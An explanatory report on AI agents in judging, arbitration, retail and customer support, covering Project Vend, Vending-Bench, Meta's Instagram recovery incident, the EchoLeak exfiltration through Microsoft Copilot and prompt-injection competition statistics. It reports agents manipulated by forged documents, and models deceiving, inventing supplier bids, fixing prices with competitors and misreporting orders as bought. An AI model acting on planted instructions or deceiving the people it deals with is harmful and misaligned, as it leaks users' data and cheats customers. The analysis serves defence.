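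*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges on a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case, which the judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy for the defendant didn't, although it did sway the human judges.

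Whether this result counts in the model's favour depends on what judges are for. University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes the Post as saying that the result highlights either the fallibility of human judges or "their superior wisdom." Posner and Saran lean towards the second reading. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of their study, they conclude that AI should support human judges rather than try to replicate them.

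The finding that a sympathetic defendant didn't sway GPT-4o is also narrow, since it comes from one older model and one case. It doesn't show that models are generally unaffected by irrelevant influences, because claims of kinship and rank swayed other models in the persuasion experiments.

### The same question twenty times

A model judge can also decide the same case differently when asked again. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested this in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, using 500 cases built from split federal appeals. They had o1 change the names and present both sides equally strongly. Then they asked three models each question 20 times in identical words, with the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, set to zero. Suttle and Lillis took their American cases from this set of 500.

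Claude 3.5 still gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. This is probably because different servers can do the same arithmetic in a slightly different order, and the resulting rounding errors may be enough to change a close decision. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to a Virginia judge whom the state's Supreme Court removed from the bench after he settled a hard child custody question by tossing a coin.

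The comparison is a little unfair, because one odd answer in 20 runs was enough for a question to count as unstable. An answer that a model gives 2% of the time has a 33% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs. These models also date from 2024. Newer ones are still somewhat unstable, since the large closed models in the Suttle and Lillis study gave their most common answer 89% to 97% of the time when they saw only the facts.

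A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. This result is more worrying for human review, because a reviewer who sees only one answer from a pair would have no reason to object to it.

Instability is easier to deal with than persuadability. An operator can ask the model the same question 20 times, take the majority answer and send close votes to a person. But a majority vote doesn't correct for a skilled advocate's influence, because the same brief pushes every run in the same direction.

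Asking a second model may not help much either. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed with the actual court about 53% of the time and Gemini 1.5 about 46%, which is not a poor result on questions that divided the judges. Any two models, however, agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time. The summaries may have accidentally favoured one side, or the models may share leanings because their developers trained them in similar ways. If the second explanation is right, an appeal from one model to another would often produce the same decision.

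### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept the decision, or award, of a neutral arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US non-profit, opened an AI arbitrator to its customers in November 2025. It handles only two-party construction disputes, decides them on documents alone, and can be used only if both parties agree, according to the launch statement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The model therefore does not have to judge whether a witness is telling the truth. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, an AAA official said in an account published by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

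The parties first file their documents and correct the model's summaries of their claims and evidence. The model then analyses the key issues, and a human arbitrator comments on the analysis. Finally, the model drafts an award, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite before signing. The parties never see the analysis or the draft, according to the AAA's product page, *AI Arbitrator*. They can therefore correct the model if it misreads their evidence, but not if it draws a bad inference from that evidence.

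The AAA insists that a human always decides the case, but its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) call the model's draft a "preliminary decision," which is a more candid description. This is prior review, but the conditions for it are not ideal. The arbitrator normally has to issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. The claimant's $2,500 fee has to cover both the AAA's costs and the arbitrator's pay, so it won't buy many hours of an expert's time. The arbitrator also starts from a finished draft, and automation bias makes it tempting to accept it.

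Little can be done about a mistake once an award is signed. Under the AAA's rules, the arbitrator can correct clerical and calculation errors in it but can't reconsider the decision. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government in *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that American courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning either. Horton doubts that even an invented citation would be enough to overturn an award. In the first US case on the question, a claimant alleged that a human arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the dispute, but the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction.

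In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award because a sole arbitrator had relied on an AI tool, unrelated to the American Arbitration Association's (AAA), that invented every legal citation. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), the court allowed arbitrators to use AI for assistance but not to let it drive the decision. This limit is hard to enforce. False citations exposed this arbitrator's reliance on AI, but an award that a model wrote with real citations and an arbitrator signed unread would look like any other. The case note *Québec* in Arbitration Matters says the issue for the court was whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure that the parties chose. Parties who opt in to the AAA's process at least know that a model will write the first draft.

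The AAA's AI arbitrator may have few results to judge it by so far. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the arbitrator had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The AAA advertises decisions that are 20% to 25% faster and at least 35% cheaper. Those figures come from testing, not real disputes, because the AAA had already published them in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* in October 2025, before the launch.

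The AAA also offers a Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI arbitrator's reasoning to one party's submission and predicts an outcome. The AAA says the tool is meant to help parties assess their chances before they file. But a party could also run many drafts of its brief through the simulator and file the one with the best predicted outcome. Lawyers already rehearse before mock judges, but the simulator uses the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator that drafts the real award. If the rules required the human arbitrator to form a provisional view of the case before seeing the model's analysis, the arbitrator would be better placed to notice a brief tailored to the model.

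## A shop run by a language model

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, let a language model run a shop. The model set prices and granted discounts without human approval, whereas a human has to sign the awards that the American Arbitration Association's model drafts. The shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in spring 2025.

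The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge, and it could change checkout prices directly. It also searched the web for products, kept notes on its finances and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service.

Andon Labs staff did the physical work of restocking the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler, though nobody told the model this, and the model's email tool couldn't send real emails. Its dealings with suppliers were therefore partly staged, but it did control the shop's prices.

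### Discounts for the asking

The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. It was much worse at protecting its money. Employees persuaded it to issue many discount codes, and others used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted them. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube, a heavy metal novelty that became popular after one employee jokingly requested one.

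An employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when nearly all the shop's customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests for discounts. This is consistent with the agent's firm refusal of requests for dangerous goods, since developers train models to refuse those.

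The agent also made mistakes that no customer had talked it into. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the drink was free. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and over two days it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer.

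The shop lost money, most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid. The agent had quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, so it might well have made a loss even with well-behaved customers.

### A false employee and $5 MacBooks

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Together they used six models and had more than 500 users. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts total sales at over $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. Some gave discounts after being explicitly told not to.

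One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a happy hour and sold $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer asked for a thousand of these, the agent agreed to sell $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 with the new credit. Another customer ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent estimated that the happy hour had brought in $40 of revenue on goods that would cost about $493,000. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. The check came late but still in time, because nobody had yet bought the goods to fill the orders.

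A different trick exploited the software around the model. Customers copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and used the copy to get an agent to agree to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The Slack connection passed on only the user's name, so the agent had no good way to tell the two accounts apart. The agent was a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler. The trick failed because a human still had to make the final purchase.

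### What changed in the second phase

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's December follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), lists the agent's new tools, which included customer records, a web browser for comparing suppliers and an inventory that always showed what the shop had paid for each item. The agent could also create payment links, which let it collect a customer's money before ordering anything. It still had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a human before each purchase.

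Anthropic also made the agent follow procedures. It had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Previously, it had tended to quote a low price and an optimistic date. Customers now paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. During this phase, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

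The other major addition was a supervising model named Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. It set sales targets and instructed Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision. Afterwards, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both of these gave up the entire revenue from a sale. The supervisor refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved roughly 89% of them overall. Some of the approvals may have been justified. Still, Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive.

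The procedures probably worked better than the supervisor because they gave the agent a relevant fact. A customer's story about loyalty or hardship doesn't change what a tungsten cube costs, and an agent that can see the cost is less likely to sell below it. The supervisor added only a second opinion from the same model. Suppose a plea works on a model 30% of the time. If the supervisor's judgment were independent, the plea would work on both only 9% of the time. If the same pleas tend to work on both, the figure stays close to 30%.

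Anthropic judged that procedures were among the most useful changes. This is plausible, but Anthropic had no control shop to test it, changed the model, instructions and tools in overlapping steps, and was dealing with employees who had begun to tire of haggling. The procedures were also only instructions to the model, and no code enforced them. The human check on purchases was a firmer limit because the agent could not pay without it.

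### What customers could still get

Better bookkeeping did little to help the agents handle unusual requests. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's minimum.

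While employees were voting on a name for the supervisor, one of them claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organization had voted for "Big Dawg", and then suggested changing this to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius accepted the votes and announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive, in place of the supervisor. In all three cases, a human had to point out the problem or take back control.

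### Forged board papers in a newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try both versions of the shop over three weeks. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025; also published in To Vima) describes the result. Stern stocked the machine by hand. It had no sensors or locks, so the newsroom relied on an honour system and a makeshift camera.

The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7 without a supervisor. It stuck to its rules while only a few people used it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then claimed that the agent was violating a company rule, which he had made up, and told it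 to stop charging. It cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away.

Stern reported that the shop was by then more than $1,000 in the red, although the headline reads "hundreds of dollars." The newsroom later returned the PlayStation, which may explain the difference.

After a week, Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash took over. For a while the new version rejected price cuts and special orders. Long then produced a PDF that described the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. Forged board minutes suspended all for-profit sales and the supervisor's power to approve decisions. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, which accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything was free again. The article does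 not report this version's loss separately.

The supervisor failed here partly because it shared Claudius's weaknesses and partly because its only evidence about the board was the papers and what Claudius told it. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, had filled up. That could well have contributed, particularly in a conversation of 140 messages, but a better memory would not have shown that the minutes were forged. A call to Andon Labs would have revealed the forgery, as would an authorization check that let only certain accounts suspend sales. A price floor in the checkout's code would have kept the goods from becoming free whatever the agents believed.

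Human review didn't prevent every bad purchase either. Andon Labs had said in August that a person took the final step in buying anything. If that was also true in the newsroom, someone approved the purchase of a PlayStation and a fish, perhaps to see what would happen, although another person in the same role had refused to buy MacBooks for resale at $5.

Each version ran only once in the newsroom, and the reporters had a week of practice on the first before they tried the second. The model also had fewer safeguards than the ones Anthropic offers the public, according to Logan Graham, who heads the company's testing team. The trial shows that determined people could get past a supervising model, but it can't show how often ordinary customers would. People made similar attempts on Andon Labs' other machines, usually several a day at each site. Because the sums were small, the results are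 harder to apply to businesses with more at stake, which would presumably have better safeguards but face more determined thieves.

### Trials with newer models

In 2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to trick Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and called the request officially approved. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo rejected it. The agent also refused to supply firearms, marijuana and edible insects.

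This is encouraging, but the forged board papers were a harder test, because they showed whether someone with official-looking documents could get ordinary goods for free. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, took the rejected letter as evidence that illegal goods were hard to get from an AI, but even the 2025 shop had refused sensitive orders. Vendo failed in a more mundane way. Faced with dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference.

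Simulations allow closer comparisons between models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, created by Andon Labs, in which each model runs a vending business for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to exploit the model, and its score is the average of five runs. Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid over $9,000 for a worthless upgrade to a supplier "membership."

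Training may be part of the reason. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 without a component used for Opus 4.7 that taught business skills and resistance to hostile agents, because it had contributed to dishonesty. Andon Labs found none of the deception in Opus 4.8 that it had seen in recent Claude models, though the model still fixed prices with competitors. But Opus 4.8 also did much better with less reasoning. Andon Labs thinks that long reasoning filled the context window, so the model had to condense its records more often and forgot more.

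Later models made more money but behaved worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier deceptive models. Vending Times reported that in a contest with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and broke 11 agreements with its competitors. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also describes the model inventing supplier bids and ignoring refunds, which doesn't help customers the way breaking a price-fixing agreement might. An owner who chose an agent by its profits could end up with one that cheats the people it deals with.

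Andon Labs has given other agents much larger budgets. In Stockholm, an agent running on Google's Gemini got $21,000 to run a café. It arranged permits and hired staff, but within about a month it had spent over $16,000, some of it on opening costs, and taken in $5,700, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Without being tricked, the agent also bought canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves. Andon Labs again blamed the context window, saying the agent lost track of old orders once they dropped out of it.

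Luna, the agent that runs a San Francisco shop called Andon Market, has a $100,000 budget, a credit card and a three-year lease, according to NDTV's *Andon Market*. It handles hiring, stock and prices. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after a reminder of the policy it had written itself. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, so their wages don't depend on Luna's decisions or on how well the shop does.

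## Meta's assistant for recovering Instagram accounts

In spring 2026, people exploited an AI support tool at Meta to get into other people's Instagram accounts, including their private messages. This went on for about six weeks before Meta noticed.

### Why Meta automated account recovery

Someone who forgets a password, or whose password a thief has changed, needs the company to let them back in. Meta had a poor record of doing this. In March 2024, 41 attorneys general complained to Meta in a letter published by their national association (NAAG, 2024). According to the letter, complaints in New York about account takeovers on Meta's platforms rose from 73 in 2019 to 783 in 2023. The letter also quotes a business owner who tried every form in the help center and never got a reply. When NAAG announced the letter, it explained that people who couldn't get help from Meta were asking their attorneys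 general instead.

The plaintiffs in a *Class Action Complaint* (2024) allege that layoffs in late 2022 and early 2023 "decimated" Meta's support team. Meta later acknowledged that its account support had often fallen short, as PhoneArena reported. In December 2025, Meta promised more recovery tools for 2026 in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025).

Meta (2026) announced the wide release of its AI support assistant in March. The assistant was available at any hour, usually answered in under five seconds and could take some actions itself, such as resetting a password. Meta had also begun offering it to people who couldn't log in, starting with certain cases in the US and Canada. Meta called the Instagram recovery tool High Touch Support.

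### Six weeks of password resets

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains what went wrong. A locked-out user could ask the tool to email a link for setting a new password. Such a link normally also verifies identity, because only someone who can read the owner's email can use it. This works only if the link goes to an address already on the account. Meta's system sent the link to whatever address the person supplied, so a thief could get it without access to the owner's email.

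The attackers also disguised their location to appear near the account's owner, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) suggests that the assistant relied on location when deciding whom to help. If so, that evidence was weak, because cheap commercial services let anyone appear to be in another city.

Many attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. Others wanted an audience, and posted pro-Iranian messages from the account of the Space Force's chief master sergeant. Sephora, the beauty retailer, also reportedly lost its account. Hackers defaced the old Obama White House account that weekend as well, but Meta disputes that they used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

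Meta dates the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31 in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The flaw may be older, since Engadget cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing it since March. Anyone who got in could have read direct messages, contact details and dates of birth. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), addressed to users on June 12, says that intruders may also have reached linked Facebook and Threads accounts. Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had viewed.

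### How many accounts

The Maine filing lists a total of 20,225 people affected. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security) reported this as "at least 20,225", while *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (The Decoder, 2026) called it both a minimum and an upper bound.

The filings support treating the number as an upper bound. Maine's form gives it without "at least". According to the Nebraska letter, Meta counted 37 users in that state by including accounts where someone had reset the password through the tool, there was no two-factor authentication, and an unauthorized person had probably logged in. Meta calls the result an upper bound because the real owners may have made some of those logins. SecurityWeek applies the same reasoning to the total in the national filing. An owner who had lost access to an old mailbox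 and typed in a new address could look much like a thief in Meta's records.

*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (The Star, 2026) cites a larger figure from internal Meta documents that The New York Times saw. According to the documents, the attack affected about 34,000 accounts, and hackers breached 20,000 of them. The two counts are compatible if attackers targeted the other 14,000 but couldn't enter them. The documents also record more than 3,500 changed usernames. Few owners would rename an account just after recovering it, so the number of real takeovers is probably between 3,500 and 20,225.

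### Accounts with two-factor authentication

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Early reports disagreed about whether it had stopped the attackers. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) said that attackers could complete this step by changing the email address. According to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong said that a secondary account was hacked despite having two-factor authentication.

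Most of the conflict comes from treating a password reset as a login. The flaw let attackers reset the password on a protected account, but they still needed the second code to log in. Engadget corrected its story on June 10 to make this distinction. An owner who found the password changed could reasonably have thought someone had broken in.

Meta's count can't show whether the method worked on accounts with two-factor authentication, because it excludes them by definition. The attackers' own statements are better evidence. Krebs on Security reported that they told their Telegram followers the method failed on protected accounts, and people advertising an exploit have little reason to understate what it can do. Wong's secondary account remains unexplained, but one unconfirmed case is weak evidence of a general bypass.

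### Persuasion or a missing check

The first report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, blamed the use of a chatbot for critical support work. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to trickery. On this reading, the attackers talked the assistant into misusing its privileges. But Meta told Nebraska that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that a bug in separate code had left the email address unchecked.

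The two explanations require different fixes. If attackers persuaded the model, some wordings should have worked better than others, and the fix is to train or instruct the model to be more suspicious. If the code never compared the addresses, a plain request should have worked as well as a clever one. Meta would then need to make the code compare them, because a better model would not fix the flaw.

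The public evidence about the attack fits Meta's explanation better. In a video that 404 Media described, the attacker politely asks for the change, without inventing an emergency or claiming to be anyone important. Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", thought that the case hardly qualified as prompt injection. However, attackers publish their successes, so the video doesn't show how often the same request failed. Meta also has a motive to blame an ordinary bug, because it is promoting AI support across its products. But one of its lawyers gave this explanation to state officials, and the repairs listed in the letter all concern code and accounts, with no mention of retraining the model.

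"Functioned as intended" is still a generous description. Brian Westnedge, an executive at the security firm Red Sift, told the Miami Herald that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". The tool was a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler, because it did its job correctly but for people who had no right to the accounts.

The check on the address would have determined whether the thief got in, however easily the model could be persuaded. The tool existed to handle requests for reset links, so without the check, even a model nobody could persuade would have passed on the thief's request. If the check had worked, the code would have rejected that request even if the model were easy to persuade.

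Meta could instead have shown the model the address on file and told it to refuse any other. A thief could then have tried the tactics from the Wharton experiments, and the account's security would have depended heavily on how easily the model could be persuaded. The model might also have revealed the owner's address.

Making the model more suspicious would also have turned away real owners. A thief can type the same sentence as an owner who has lost access to their email, and the model can't tell them apart from that sentence alone. If it refuses half of such requests at random, it turns away half of the owners along with half of the thieves, and a thief can move on to another account.

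### What Meta withdrew

Meta says that on May 31, the day it discovered the abuse, it disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It made everyone with a potentially affected account pass a security check and told them to choose new passwords. It also promised to repair the check on email addresses before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. In its June 12 notice, Meta told users that it had fixed the bug. According to the Maine form, Meta did not offer identity theft protection.

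Some users reported losing their accounts after Meta said it had fixed the problem. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, wrote that Telegram users claimed on June 2 that the method still worked. According to Android Authority, others alleged that Meta had only removed a button from the app and left the service behind it running. If so, the fix would not have stopped anyone who could contact the service with a script. Nobody has confirmed the allegation, and Meta's new security check would itself have temporarily locked some owners out.

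Meta does not appear to have announced the tool's return. But it paused only this recovery experiment and kept the rest of its AI support, according to Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), which drew on the New York Times report. By August, Meta had made an AI assistant its main support option for developers (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta makes AI Developer Assistant its primary support option*).

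Withdrawing the tool hurts honest users, who still have trouble reaching a person at Meta. MacRumors (2026) reported that some victims of the takeovers couldn't get their accounts back through the AI and had no option to speak to a human. CyberInsider described similar complaints about being sent from one automated system to another. Someone who runs a business through Instagram can lose income during a few weeks without an account.

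Meta has not published enough information to measure this downside. It has not said how many owners the tool helped back into their accounts. In its March announcement, Meta said that most people who gave feedback on the assistant were positive, but that feedback covers every kind of support request and comes only from users who chose to respond.

Human staff would not necessarily have been safer. The Next Web argues that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity, but thieves have long stolen usernames by bribing telecom employees to transfer a victim's phone number. A person might have become suspicious after the tenth request for a short username, but would still have needed a reliable way to establish who owned the account.

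### Testing entitlement in code

It is safest for the model to work out what the user wants and pass the request on, while ordinary code checks whether the user is entitled to it. For a forgotten password, the model needs to supply only the account name. The recovery service can then look up the account's email address and send the link there. If the model cannot choose the address, a persuasive thief can at worst cause the real owner to receive an unwanted email.

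As in Hardy's remedy for the compiler, the person making the request has to supply the permission, in this case access to the account owner's mailbox. The model doesn't have to judge whether that person sounds honest, so Meta could replace it with another model without weakening the protection.

Code can be wrong, and by Meta's account it was wrong here. A missing check can let every attacker through, whereas a model may refuse some of them, but the missing check is much easier to find. One test with an address that didn't belong to the account should have exposed the bug, while even a thousand refusals can't prove that a model will refuse the next request. After the launch, Meta could also have counted the links sent to addresses not on file, which should have been zero. The accounts in the Maine filing average about 450 a day over the period of the breach.

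The difficult cases are owners who can no longer use their old mailbox. A strict match between addresses locks them out along with the thieves, so Meta needs other evidence, such as a device the owner has used for years or an identity document. Code can check the device. A model could collect the documents and explain the process, but a trained person should decide when the evidence is unclear. Meta could also write to the old address and wait a few days before changing anything, so the real owner has a chance to object. Recovery would then be slower than Meta advertised, but only for people whose identity it can't confirm at once.

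## Office assistants that read private data and outside text

Checking whether a user is entitled to an action, the safeguard that failed in Meta's recovery tool, does little to protect an office assistant, because the user is normally an employee with every right to the files it opens. The danger comes from other material the assistant reads for that employee, such as email from strangers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the best-known case, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft builds into Outlook, Teams and its other office programs.

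The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. Its researchers showed that an outsider could steal a company's confidential data by emailing one of its employees, who didn't have to click on anything. The email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot then searched the employee's mail and files for relevant text and put what it found, including the outsider's email, into a single prompt. Instructions in the email led the model to pick out sensitive details from the other material and write them into the web address of an image in its answer. The program displaying the answer automatically tried to load the image, which sent the address, and the data in it, to the outsider's server.

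Microsoft had prepared for this kind of attack. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and the browser loaded images only from approved sites. The email got past the classifier because it read like a normal request to a colleague. The filter didn't recognize the format of the link. One of the approved sites was a Microsoft service that fetched pages from other sites on request, so the attacker could use it as a relay.

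EchoLeak depended on a combination that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. The untrusted text is how the attacker reaches the model, and removing any one of the three would have stopped the attack. The way out is the easiest to overlook. Copilot could not send email on its own, so an administrator checking its list of tools might have concluded that it couldn't leak data, but it could do so by displaying a picture.

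Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips images and the type of link involved from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. A victim would have had trouble noticing, because the attacker's email could include an instruction to Copilot not to mention it, and the only visible trace might have been a broken image. But the stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's relay, so the company presumably had some records to check.

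### Two public competitions

A single working attack proves that a weakness exists but gives little evidence of how often attempts succeed. The best public evidence on success rates comes from two large competitions in which people tried to manipulate AI agents.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier one, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 models to violate their policies. More than 62,000 attempts worked, or about 3.4%. Participants did far better when they planted text in material from third parties than when they typed to the agent directly. For breaches of confidentiality, the success rates were 29.8% for planted text and 7.8% for typed text. For prohibited actions, they were 36.8% and 4.2%. These rates are probably higher than 3.4% because they count sessions, which can each contain many attempts.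 Planted text is the main threat to an office assistant because strangers can't type to it but can send it email.

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the later competition with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read while doing a harmless task for its user. In one scenario, the agent was checking a mailbox for urgent messages, and the participant controlled the text of a marketing email. The participant had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

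Some attacks succeeded against every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools such as email or shopping functions, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operated a computer through its screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

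Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while a stranger emailing a company usually has neither advantage. Most of the models also ran without reasoning, which may have made them more vulnerable.

In another respect, though, the rates are too low. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave its user no sign of it, but someone stealing a tax return may not need to keep the theft hidden afterward. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those didn't count because its reply gave the user some sign of what it had done.

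The concealment rule explains why users can't be relied on to catch these attacks. They mostly read the agent's final answer, which looks like a normal summary when an attack succeeds. Most agents also keep a log of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively.

### What repeated attempts add

For Claude Opus 4.5, the repeated-attempt formula with q = 0.5% gives an attacker a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The chance passes 50% at the 139th attempt.

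The competition offers a test of this prediction. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 over 37 scenarios, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one should have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios, or 30 of them. Participants succeeded in only 13. They didn't spread their attempts evenly, which explains some of the gap, but the successes were also concentrated in scenarios where the model was weak.

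A test of Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar result. VentureBeat reported that when the model controlled a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula would put the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once at 86% by the tenth attempt and nearly 100% by the 200th. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

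An average rate therefore overstates the risk for some tasks and understates it for others. A company can't tell from the average which applies to its own tasks, so it would have to test its own assistant with its own tools and documents.

Attackers can also develop a text against one model and reuse it on many others. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. One participant wrote 63 successful attacks that differed by only a few words and together worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Emailing such a text to many assistants costs almost nothing. If a thousand assistants read a message that works on 0.5% of them, it would compromise about five.

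### Results for newer models

Developers publish the results of a new model's safety tests in a document called a system card. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks submitted to its competitions. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
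|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
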